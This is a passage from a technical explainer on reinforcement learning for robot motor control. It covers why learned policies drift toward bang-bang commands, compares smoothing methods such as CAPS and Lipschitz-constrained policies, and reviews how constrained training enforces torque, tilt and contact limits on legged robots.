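Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use the same mathematics to explain what learned policies do. They take one motor with a command $a$ between −1 and 1, and assume that the command affects the state $s$ linearly:

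$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a$$

Here $f$ is how the state would change with no command, and $g$ is how much a unit of command adds to that. Most robots roughly fit this description. A joint's acceleration is linear in its torque, and the torque from a PD controller is linear in the target angle until the motor reaches its limit. The aim is to maximise the total of $r(s) - c(a)$ over time, where $r$ is the reward for the state and $c$ is a penalty on the command.

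Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from the 1950s, turns this into a separate choice at each instant. It introduces a quantity $p$, the *costate*, which measures how much the future reward would rise if each part of the state were slightly higher now. An optimal command has to maximise

$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big)$$

Only the terms $k\,a$ and $-c(a)$ in $H$ depend on the command $a$, where $k = p^{\top} g(s)$ is the future value of a unit of command. The best command therefore maximises $k\,a - c(a)$. If $k$ is 0.6, for example, it maximises $0.6\,a - c(a)$.

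| Cost on the command | Quantity to maximise | Best command | Rule for any $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6a$ | 1 | Full power in the direction of $k$ |
| $\lvert a \rvert$ | $0.6a - \lvert a \rvert$ | 0 | Zero if $k$ is between −1 and 1, otherwise full power |
| $a^2$ | $0.6a - a^2$ | 0.3 | $k/2$, capped at full power |

Without a penalty on the command, the size of $k$ makes no difference. Full power is the best choice whether a unit of command is worth 0.001 or 0.6. The unrewarded waist joint ended up against its stop for the same reason, but here $k$ changes sign as the robot moves, so the command flips from one extreme to the other.

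The cost on $\lvert a \rvert$ saves energy but doesn't make the motor run smoothly. If $k$ rises from 0.6 to 1.5, the best command jumps from 0 to 1. Only the squared cost produces intermediate commands, and the motor still runs at full power whenever $k$ is above 2. As with the waist penalty, too small a weight has no effect. With a cost of $0.1a^2$ and $k = 0.6$, the best command without the cap is 3, so the motor runs at full power.

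The principle doesn't determine the command when $k$ is exactly zero, because every command is equally good at that instant. If $k$ stays at zero for a while, the theoretical solution may have to switch infinitely often, which is known as *chattering*. A digital controller can't do that, because it issues a fixed number of commands per second, but it can still switch at every step. The principle holds for continuous time and needs further assumptions in discrete time. Seyde and colleagues argue that the time steps in common benchmarks are short enough for the principle to be a good approximation.

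### Policies that can use only full power

Most learned policies choose each command from a normal distribution, which covers the whole range. Seyde and colleagues instead let the policy choose only −1 or 1, so it could not give gentle commands. They tested this change on four quite different algorithms, including one that learned from images, and on simulated tasks that included a running cheetah and a walking humanoid.

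The restricted policies did about as well as the originals on most tasks. One exception was balancing a pole on a cart under a reward that penalises large commands. The restricted policy swung the pole up and kept it upright, but it kept incurring the penalty because it couldn't issue a small command. The restriction also worsened one algorithm's performance on the cart tasks generally and another's on a task of spinning an object with a finger.

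Even the unrestricted policies used the extremes heavily, especially on the walker, the quadruped and the finger task. To check that the restricted policies weren't just benefiting from better exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to copy a trained unrestricted one. New policies limited to the extremes copied it about as well as unrestricted ones did on every task except the humanoid.

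Bang-bang policies held up about as well as continuous ones when Seyde and colleagues changed the simulated robots' masses, shapes and friction. The same was true when they tested finished policies with noisy, stuck and delayed sensors and with far fewer commands per second. A likely reason is that a heavy body responds slowly, so it averages out rapid switching in its motors. None of these tests modelled gearbox wear or motor heating, so they don't show that bang-bang control is safe on hardware. A policy that would ruin its motors can still score well on both return and robustness in simulation.

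### How penalties on commands can stop exploration

Adding a penalty on squared commands to the reward makes intermediate commands optimal, but Seyde and colleagues found that it can also prevent a policy from learning at all. They made three versions each of a cart, a walker and a quadruped task. The first version had frequent rewards. The second had sparse rewards, which the policy earned only when it was already doing fairly well. The third had sparse rewards and a penalty of half the average squared command.

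With frequent rewards, policies restricted to full power performed about as well as unrestricted ones. With sparse rewards and the penalty, the unrestricted policies learned to do nothing and finished with a return of about zero. Before a policy has found any reward, it can raise its return only by shrinking its commands, and a robot that barely moves is unlikely to find the reward later. The restricted policies solved these tasks. All their possible commands incurred the same penalty of 0.5 per step, so they could not reduce it by moving less, and their large movements eventually led them to the reward.

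A penalty on motor commands can make a policy stop exploring before it finds the reward. This is less of a danger in walking, where most rewards depend on matching a commanded speed at every step, than in a task like stacking bricks, where random movement almost never succeeds. Bohez and colleagues suggest minimising the penalty while keeping the reward above a chosen minimum. Early in training, when the policy is far below that minimum, the algorithm puts nearly all the weight on the reward. The penalty starts to matter once the policy can do the task. This doesn't help a policy find a sparse reward, but it removes much of the incentive to stop exploring.

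### Penalising changes instead of size

A large command is sometimes necessary, for instance to catch a fall, and it is mostly the switching that damages gears. Many locomotion rewards therefore include an *action-rate penalty* on the difference between successive commands, $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert$, or its square. The squared penalty is zero for a steady command at full power and 4 for a switch from −1 to 1. Some rewards add a second-order term, $\lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2} \rVert$, which is zero for a steady ramp and large for a command that goes up and straight back down.

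The penalty's weight is hard to set. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, warn that the policy may do very little if the weight is too large, and that the penalty may have no effect if the weight is too small. When Seyde and colleagues penalised both the size of the commands and the changes between them, the commands became smaller and smoother. But the gaits were only slightly more robust, and the quadruped did worse on its original reward.

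Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, moved the penalty out of the reward. A simulator calculates the reward, so the learning algorithm has to discover by trial which changes to the network reduce a penalty there. A penalty on the network's own outputs is simpler to optimise, because the algorithm can calculate exactly how each parameter affects it. Their method, CAPS ("conditioning for action policy smoothness"), subtracts two such terms from the training objective $J$:

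$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T \,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert - \lambda_S \,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's command in state $s$. The temporal term, with weight $\lambda_T$, compares the commands in two successive states. The spatial term, with weight $\lambda_S$, compares the commands in the current state and a slightly altered state $\bar{s}_t$. The algorithm makes $\bar{s}_t$ by adding random noise about as large as the sensors' error to the current state. The spatial term matters most on a real robot, where a noisy sensor would otherwise make the commands jump even when the robot is still.

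Mysore and colleagues first tried CAPS on a toy problem. An agent sees the gap between its position and a goal, and its command is added to its position, so the ideal command equals the gap. Ordinary algorithms instead learned something close to a switch between two values. If those values are 0.5 and −0.5 and the gap is 0.1, the agent overshoots and the gap becomes −0.4. The next command brings the gap back to 0.1, and the cycle repeats forever.

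Bang-bang control isn't optimal in this problem, so Pontryagin's principle doesn't explain the switching. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to oscillate early in training and got stuck in a local optimum. With CAPS, the commands came close to the ideal straight line. Rapid switching can thus come from the objective or from the learning process, and a smoothness term can help in both cases.

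### Smoother commands on a drone

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a small four-rotor drone whose controller had to match the turning rates a pilot requested. An earlier neural controller, Neuroflight, had a carefully designed reward for smooth control and was fairly smooth in simulation, but on the real drone its commands oscillated enough to overheat the motors. They compared Neuroflight's best version with a hand-tuned classical PID controller (a PD controller with an extra term for accumulated error) and with ten policies trained for each combination of CAPS terms. These are the averages from real flights.

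| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Oscillation score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The oscillation score multiplies the strength of each frequency in the motor signal by the frequency itself, so a 20-hertz swing counts ten times as much as an equally strong 2-hertz swing. Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut this score by 96 per cent and the current by 79 per cent, but its tracking error was 79 per cent higher. Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for real flight, though it might be too large for a racing pilot.

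The classical controller had the lowest tracking error and used about a third of Neuroflight's current, so the severe oscillation came from the learned controller, not the drone. CAPS used even less current, though some of that saving may come from following the pilot less closely.

The CAPS policies also had a much simpler reward than Neuroflight's, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the two CAPS terms. A comparison in simulation comes closer, because policies with and without CAPS had the same reward, for tracking alone. Those with CAPS tracked about as well as those without it and never used more than 20 per cent of the motors' power. CAPS was also more reliable than Neuroflight. All ten CAPS policies could fly, whereas most Neuroflight policies transferred badly to the real drone.

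### Why not filter the output?

Engineers have long smoothed jerky signals with a *low-pass filter*, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. Adding one to a finished policy can make control worse, though it seems easier than retraining. Mysore and colleagues adjusted three kinds of filter to work well with a classical controller, then tried each with a good policy on the toy problem. Two made the policy overshoot and wobble a little, and the third made it lose control completely.

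A filter smooths a signal but also delays it. In the toy problem, the ideal policy always commands exactly the remaining gap, so without a filter, an agent that starts 1 unit from the goal arrives in one step. If a filter replaces each command with the average of the last five, the agent reaches the goal after three steps but keeps going, because the average still includes the large early commands. It overshoots by 0.81 units, swings back to 0.84 short of the goal, then goes 0.88 past it, and the swings keep growing.

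A policy that commanded only half the gap would settle under the same filter. An engineer can make that change in a classical controller by lowering a gain, but a trained network has no such setting, and its responses may depend on details of how the unfiltered robot reacted during training.

Training with the filter in place lets the policy adapt to the delay, but the filter's output also depends on earlier commands, so the same command in the same state can have different results. The network can't tell these cases apart unless it also receives the earlier commands. Mysore and colleagues added them to the input and got training with the filter to work on simple tasks, but not on the drone. Christmann and colleagues describe filtering as common and effective in robotics, although the policy's raw output can oscillate even more behind a filter.

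### Limiting how steeply commands can change

A bang-bang policy jumps from one extreme to the other when the state crosses some boundary, however small the crossing. A *Lipschitz* condition rules this out. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le K\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

for any two inputs. If $K$ is 10, a sensor error of 0.02 can change the command by at most 0.2, and the input has to change by at least 0.2 before the command can go from −1 to 1.

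Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, brought the idea to humanoid walking. They had noticed that policies trained with smoothness penalties in the reward also had less steep networks, although nothing in the training asked for that. Their method, LCP, penalises the steepness directly by subtracting

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s) \rVert^2\Big]$$

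from the objective, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of command $a$ in state $s$. For a single command with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed random spread $\sigma$, this average works out to $\lambda$ times the squared slope of $\mu$ divided by $\sigma^2$. Despite the method's name, it sets no firm limit. Chen and colleagues started from a limit on the steepest slope in any state, which is too hard to compute, and replaced it with a penalty on the average over the states that the robot visits. A policy can still react very sharply in a rare state.

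A simulation study compared LCP with other remedies, using three training runs for each method. It measured jitter as the third derivative of the motor commands, and task return counted only how well the robot followed the commanded velocity.

| Method | Jitter of the commands | Energy use | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter during training | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
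| Smoothness penalties in the reward | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| LCP | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |

LCP removed 92 per cent of the jitter and reduced the return by about 10 per cent. Its average return was slightly lower than with smoothness penalties, but the gap was smaller than the variation between LCP runs. Apart from the lower jitter, its main advantage over the penalties is that it has one weight to set instead of several. That weight still matters, since large values slowed learning. Chen and colleagues ran LCP policies on four types of real humanoid without further training.

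Shin and colleagues limit the slope by rescaling the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and the table's largest *singular value* is the most that this multiplication can stretch the difference between two inputs. Dividing the weights by this value caps the stretch at a factor of 1. If every layer is capped this way and the functions between the layers don't stretch differences either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Unlike LCP's penalty, this is a hard limit, but it applies everywhere, including in states where the robot needs to react fast.

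Gradient penalties like LCP's are still in use. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid system, adds the same term to its training. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work typically used the same bound for every direction of input change, and instead sets the bounds according to the task.

### Which smoothing method works best?

In more recent comparisons, LCP has less of an advantage over carefully chosen penalties. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated Unitree G1 with several methods. With only a first-order action-rate penalty, the leg commands changed at an average of 11.99 radians per second. LCP lowered this to 8.75, but a reward with both first-order and second-order penalties lowered it to 5.92. For the arms, the two methods were about equally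 smooth. LCP had a slightly smaller average error in following the commanded velocity (0.28 against 0.30 metres per second), but the combined penalties gave a higher task return (36.02 against 30.73). Panchal and colleagues had adapted LCP themselves, and its original developers might have got better results with it.

Panchal and colleagues argue that the legs and upper body need different standards of smoothness, because the legs have to react quickly to rough ground while the arms and head should stay steady. Their method sets separate limits for the upper and lower body. On the real robot, the arms' action rate was 0.10 with this method and 0.25 with the penalties, but the legs' rate was nearly the same, at 1.03 and 1.04.

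The result also depends on the robot's task. *Athena-WBC* (2026) tested humanoid policies that imitate recorded movements and found that smoothness penalties in the reward made the policies follow the recordings too cautiously. CAPS gave the most accurate tracking, but a later variant, Grad-CAPS, was better at removing fast oscillation. Grad-CAPS produced less high-frequency motion than an existing controller in most of the 4,319 recordings, while CAPS did so in only 584.

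According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), LCP smooths a controller only within a tiny neighbourhood around each state. Sensor noise can push the input outside that neighbourhood, and with one learning algorithm this made a simulated double pendulum jitter.

Another method, L2C2, compares each state with points on the way to the next one and smooths the value estimates as well as the policy. Its results vary. In *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), it reduced a simulated walker's oscillation score by 45 per cent. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) reports a reduction of only 12 per cent on a different simulated walker with the same learning algorithm, and an increase in oscillation on a pendulum.

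The ranking of methods also changes from paper to paper. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), the paper's own method reduced oscillation by 89.5 per cent on *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot that many of these papers use, while CAPS reduced it by 83.5 per cent. Ko and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and got reductions of 39 per cent with that method and 43 per cent with CAPS. In nearly all of these papers, the proposed method performs best overall, which is a reason to trust the rankings less than the broad finding that most methods reduce oscillation somewhat.

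Ko and colleagues also tested whether the more elaborate methods are worth using. They took the temporal term of CAPS alone, with squared differences, and tried 20 different weights. On three of six tasks, some of these weights gave both a higher return and less oscillation than several of the specialised methods. Choosing the best of 20 weights biases the comparison in favour of the simple term, but a designer with a simulator can run the same search, and it is a sensible approach to try first.

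Ko and colleagues' own method, DAMPER, also uses only the temporal term. Training improves a network by small steps, and sometimes a step that makes the commands smoother also lowers the estimated return. DAMPER removes the part of the smoothing step that conflicts with the return and keeps the rest. It also strengthens the smoothing step when it is weak relative to the main step. On Hopper, this cut the oscillation score from 3.06 to 0.24, while the average return fell from 3,604 to 3,078. When the conflicting part was left in, the oscillation score fell further, to 0.05, but the return fell to 317. That policy would rank best in the study on smoothness alone, but smoothness is itself a proxy, and a robot that hardly moves can score almost perfectly on it.

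## How can limits be enforced during training and on the robot?

Like the smoothness penalty, penalties for energy use, joint strain and stamping feet favour standing still, because a robot that hardly moves avoids most of them. A designer therefore has to keep the penalties from outweighing the reward for moving.

### Penalties and their weights

Suppose a robot that moves at speed $v$ earns $v$ and pays a cost of $0.2 + v^2$. The 0.2 is the cost of moving its legs at all, and the rest is effort that grows with speed. With a weight $w$ on the cost, the reward at each step is

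$$v - w\,(0.2 + v^2)$$

and standing still earns 0. The best moving speed is $1/(2w)$, which earns $1/(4w) - 0.2w$.

| Weight $w$ | Best moving speed | Reward at that speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Moves at 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.22 | Moves at 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Moves at 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.42 | −0.03 | Stands still |

As the weight rises to about 1.12, the speed falls gradually to 0.45, then drops abruptly to zero. No weight gives a speed between 0 and 0.45, so a designer can't make the robot move at 0.3 by adjusting the weight.

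With an explicit limit, the designer asks for the highest speed at which the cost stays at or below 0.7. The robot speeds up until $0.2 + v^2 = 0.7$, which gives a speed of 0.71. A weight of about 0.71 would give the same speed, but the designer would have to find it by trial and error, whereas a limit can often come from a motor's data sheet.

Bohez and colleagues saw the same jump in a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They rewarded forward speed and penalised the motors' power. The robot stood still when the penalty's weight was 0.003, but at 0.001 it ran at about 1.25 metres per second and reached the end of the course before time ran out. Capping the reward at a target speed made moderate speeds possible, but the robot still didn't move at 0.003.

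Reward weights also transfer badly between robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues tuned a reward with twelve terms for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and then used it to train a policy for ANYmal C, which weighs about twice as much. That policy followed commands poorly and moved the robot's joints far from their default angles. One of the twelve terms penalised large deviations from those angles, but on the heavier robot it was too small compared with the other terms to have much effect.

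### Limits with their own thresholds

A *constrained Markov decision process* puts explicit limits into the training problem. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor, plus one or more *cost functions* $C_k$, each with a threshold $d_k$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

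where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return.

The thresholds apply to expected totals, so they permit single violations. Suppose a designer limits a motor's average torque to 3 newton-metres. A policy that applies 2.9 newton-metres on 99 steps and 12 on the hundredth averages 2.99, which is within the limit, but the one large torque could strip a gear.

Kim and colleagues therefore use two kinds of limit. An *average constraint* suits quantities whose occasional peaks do no harm, such as the speed at which a foot slides on slippery ground. A *probabilistic constraint* assigns a score of 1 whenever something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the probability of the event. This catches the hundredth step in the torque example, but it counts a torque of 4 newton-metres the same as one of 40. A threshold of zero would forbid the event, but they found that hard to achieve with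 policies that choose their actions partly at random. They used a threshold of 2.5 per cent for most of these constraints.

### Letting training set the weight

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn it back into a penalty and let training adjust the weight. For one limit, the *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

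The policy is trained to raise $L$. After each policy update, the algorithm changes the weight $\lambda$, called the *multiplier*, by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

In the earlier example with a limit of 0.7, a multiplier of 0.5 gives a speed of 1 and a cost of 1.2, which is 0.5 above the limit. With $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier rises to 0.55 and the best speed falls to 0.91. The updates continue until the multiplier reaches about 0.71 and the cost is 0.7.

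This calculation assumes that the policy reaches its best speed after every change in the multiplier. A neural network needs many updates to do so, and the multiplier keeps rising in the meantime. By the time the policy obeys the limit, the multiplier is too high, so the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the policy breaks the limit again.

Let $x$ be the excess cost and $y$ the multiplier's distance from its correct value. Each round changes $x$ by about $-a\,y$, where $a$ measures how fast the policy responds, and changes $y$ by $\eta\,x$. These are the equations of a mass on a spring, so $x$ and $y$ oscillate. Diminishing returns, like those from the $v^2$ term in the example, damp the oscillation as friction would. A smaller $\eta$ slows the oscillation, but the policy then breaks the limit for longer at the start.

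Sometimes no multiplier is correct. If the limit in the example is 0.3, the robot could obey it by moving steadily at 0.32, but no multiplier produces that speed. Instead, the multiplier hovers around 1.12, where moving at 0.45 and standing still are equally good. If the robot moves three-quarters of the time, its average cost is 0.3 and its average speed is 0.34. Under a limit on average cost, this stop-and-go motion is better than steady movement, even though the cost exceeds 0.3 whenever the robot moves.

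Bohez and colleagues set a minimum on the reward instead of a limit on the cost, so their multiplier applies to the reward. On the simulated Minitaur, with a minimum speed of 0.5 metres per second, a single multiplier caused large swings between moving too slowly and too fast before training settled. They replaced it with a network that gives each state its own multiplier, which kept the robot closer to the target. They also rescaled the weights on reward and cost to add up to 1, because a multiplier that grows very large early in training can make learning unstable.

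The table compares the method against fixed penalty weights, with the reward capped at the target speed. Each entry gives the average speed error and the average power penalty over four training runs.

| Method | Target 0.3 m/s | Target 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.003 | −0.30 m/s, 50 W | −0.50 m/s, 61 W |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | +0.06 m/s, 155 W | +0.13 m/s, 251 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | +0.16 m/s, 213 W | +0.13 m/s, 333 W |
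| Fixed weight 0.0001 | +0.24 m/s, 430 W | +0.26 m/s, 808 W |
| Minimum speed as a limit | +0.04 m/s, 90 W | +0.05 m/s, 143 W |

At a target of 0.1 metres per second, a fixed weight of 0.001 gave equal accuracy and slightly lower power use (104 watts against 127). Fixed weights can therefore work well, but only for some targets.

In a simulated humanoid standing task, the method reduced the control penalty from 27.5 under the benchmark's own fixed penalty to 5.6, without lowering the reward. When the humanoid had to walk, the penalty fell less, from 29.6 to 21.6, and the reward fell from 0.96 to 0.87. A walking robot can save effort by slowing to the minimum speed the limit allows.

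Separate multipliers apply the limit to the expected discounted reward from each state onward, which at Minitaur's settings mostly covers the next second or so. The robot can therefore still break the limit briefly if it makes up for it soon afterwards. Bohez and colleagues also trained a real Sawyer arm to reach a target while keeping a cube in its gripper visible to a camera at least 95 per cent of the time. Over a 600-step attempt, that would allow the cube to be hidden for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds.

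### Eleven limits and one retuned weight

Kim and colleagues avoid the swinging multiplier by using a *logarithmic barrier*. Their method maximises

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

with $t = 100$. The barrier acts like a penalty whose weight is $1/(t \times \text{slack})$, where the slack is the distance to the limit. With a slack of 1, the weight is 0.01, and with a slack of 0.01, it is 1. A limit that the policy obeys easily therefore has almost no effect on training, so the designer can include limits that may turn out not to matter.

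The logarithm is undefined when a policy breaks a limit, and untrained policies nearly always do, so the algorithm sets a temporary limit just above the policy's current cost and tightens it as the cost falls. If the limit is 2.5 and the current cost is 40, the temporary limit is 40.05.

The reward has only three terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions. Eleven constraints cover everything else, including joint angles, body contact, foot height and the timing of the gait. Kim and colleagues trained policies for six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, which range from 11 to 135 kilograms. After an automatic correction for mass, they retuned only the reward weight on torque. They also adjusted some limits, such as foot clearance, which depended on the robot's size, and the range of Atlas's hip joints, which they chose after watching videos of it walking. Adjusting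 limits takes work too, but a designer can reason about a height in centimetres more easily than about a reward weight.

Two of the robots walked outdoors without further training. In about 25 minutes of data from Raibo, the costs for joint angle, joint velocity and joint torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the threshold of 0.025. But these costs are averages over the robot's twelve joints, so one joint could be out of range 30 per cent of the time without pushing the average over the threshold, if the others always stayed in range. The same dilution hid the failed leg lift in Bora's curriculum. A separate limit for each joint would prevent this.

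Kim and colleagues also compared the work of designing a trot with penalties and with constraints. With penalties, they needed nine rounds of training. They raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. A weight of 10,000 on foot slippage cut the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so they lowered that weight again. With constraints, they added one limit in each of three rounds, and every limit worked the first time. The final speed reward was 0.92, against 0.87 with penalties. This was a single scenario written by the method's developers, and an engineer with a better first guess at the weights would have needed fewer rounds with penalties.

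Constraints did not noticeably worsen Raibo's ability to follow commands. Its tracking error was 0.50 with constraints and 0.36 with the twelve-term reward, but the two rewards used different formulas for the error. When Kim and colleagues used the same formula for both and adjusted the weights, the error with constraints fell to 0.37.

### Constraints as terminations

Training often stops an attempt when a simulated robot falls, so the policy receives no later rewards. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to every limit with a method called "constraints as terminations", which takes away part of the future reward when a limit is violated, and more of it for a larger violation. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the policy can learn to recover.

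The fraction removed at each step is

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the largest fraction of the reward that violating limit $i$ can remove. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1 - \delta$.

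Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 newton-metres applies 3.6. If the largest recent excess, $c^{\max}$, is 2 and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.25 \times 0.6/2 = 0.075$. One such violation reduces the policy's future reward by 7.5 per cent. If it happens at every step, the reductions compound, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a return that would have been 99 falls to about 11. As training reduces the largest violations, $c^{\max}$ falls, so small violations remove a larger share of future reward.

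The rule works only if rewards are never negative. If each step of walking earned −1, losing future rewards would raise the total reward, and the policy would learn to break limits.

The method sets a threshold for each physical quantity but doesn't limit how often the robot may cross it. A violation is still worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than the fraction it removes. In that respect, the method is closer to a penalty than to the constrained problem it came from. Its advantage over an ordinary penalty is that the fraction doesn't depend on the units of the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy.

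Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 individual limits. The limits on knee and body collisions and on foot forces were *hard*, meaning that a violation could remove up to 100 per cent of the future reward. The rest were *soft*, and the most that a violation could remove rose from 5 to 25 per cent during training. These are the simulation results on flat ground, averaged over four training runs.

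| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all reward | 0 | Did not learn |
| All limits hard, fraction graded by size | 0 | Did not learn |
| P3O, an earlier constrained method | 593 | 8% |
| Hard and soft limits | 683 | 0.5% |

The strict versions failed, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so gets no reward to learn from. The P3O figures come from the team's own reproduction.

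The real Solo-12 then tackled stairs, a slope and a 24-centimetre platform almost as high as the robot. It succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. Limits on style, such as keeping the body level, applied only on flat ground. When they applied everywhere, the success rate fell to 34 per cent, because a robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting.

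The robot often refused to climb the stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of those attempts. Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version in which following the commanded velocity was a constraint, so refusing to move broke a limit too. That version succeeded in 85 per cent of sideways attempts, but the share of time it spent over the torque limit during them rose from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent.

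Other teams have used the termination rule for quantities that a simulator can't cap directly. A simulator can cap a motor's torque, but the force between the foot and the ground results from the robot's motion. Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, limited this force while a policy learned to imitate recorded movements, and found that the motion became gentler and smoother. A second policy, trained later to direct the first, also stayed within the limit without having been trained on it. They ran their policies on a real Solo-12. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers a legged robot with an arm, makes foot impact a hard limit because a strong impact in the Moon's low gravity could send the robot dangerously high. It treats joint torque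 and velocity as soft limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) limits torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration for Bolt, a two-legged robot without flat feet.

### Changing the weights while a real robot learns

These methods reduce violations by the end of training, which may be too late for a heavy robot learning on a real floor. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* cites an earlier test in which a four-legged robot violated its constraints about 1,300 times per 1,000 episodes while training with the algorithm that Kim and colleagues adapted.

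A multiplier starts low and takes many updates to grow, so it reacts too slowly to prevent early violations. Reward-gain adaptation, the method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, instead calculates the weights directly at each time step. It sums the squared ratio $(R_i/\tau_i)^2$ of each penalty $R_i$ to its threshold $\tau_i$, and caps the total at 1 to get $\Delta$. The main reward gets a weight of $1 - \Delta$, and the penalties share $\Delta$ in proportion to their squared ratios.

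Suppose a robot earns reward for speed, and the thresholds for roll and pitch are both 0.2 radians. At a roll of 0.1 and a pitch of 0.04, the squared ratios of tilt to threshold are 0.25 and 0.04. These become the penalty weights for roll and pitch, and speed gets the remaining 0.71. If the roll reaches 0.2, the weight on speed falls to zero and the policy is trained only to reduce the tilt. When the robot is level, both penalty weights are zero and only speed is rewarded, which avoids the problem that a fixed penalty can teach the robot to stand still. The actual calculation uses statistics of recent tilts and allows for random exploration.

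The method was compared with several others in a simulation of the Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot, over 500 training episodes. With speed as the only reward, the robot tilted more than 30 degrees and exceeded the threshold most of the time. A multiplier method kept the tilt to about 20 degrees. Three methods almost eliminated violations. There were three violations in 25,000 time steps with a carefully chosen fixed penalty, none in 25,000 with an algorithm called CRPO, and one in 50,000 with reward-gain adaptation. CRPO switches to reducing the penalties alone whenever they exceed a tolerance.

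With reward-gain adaptation, the robot reached 0.6 metres per second, matching the speed of the policy trained on speed alone. It reached about 0.3 with the other two methods. The paper reports this as a 50 per cent improvement, although 0.6 is twice 0.3.

A real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of nearly an hour each. It never fell, stayed within its tilt limit and reached about 0.3 metres per second. The robot dragged a wheeled 15-kilogram frame whose slack ropes would have caught it if it fell but did not help it balance. This is impressive for such a heavy robot, but the setup made the task easier than most. The sideways hip joints were locked, and training adjusted the shape of a rhythmic movement generated by the controller, so the robot never tried the wild motions that an ordinary untrained network produces.

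The method's theory assumes that the best behaviour has penalties near zero and that small changes to the policy have small effects. A penalty for tilting the body can fit the first assumption, but a penalty for torque cannot, because a robot needs torque to walk. A simulated one-legged hopper breaks both assumptions, yet with this method it travelled 20 per cent farther than with the default reward and used 57 per cent less torque. The method could not guarantee that the hopper stayed upright.

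More recent evidence on motor torque also favours limits over fixed penalties. *LoComposition* (2026) trained policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 to cross obstacles while using little energy. When its operational limits were written as penalties instead of constraints, the policy exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often, and the largest excess was about 14 times greater, at 37.8 newton-metres. With no limits, the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator to cross difficult terrain. The constrained policy worked on a real Go2. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap, though it could also have made the robot move less.

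### Correcting commands on the robot

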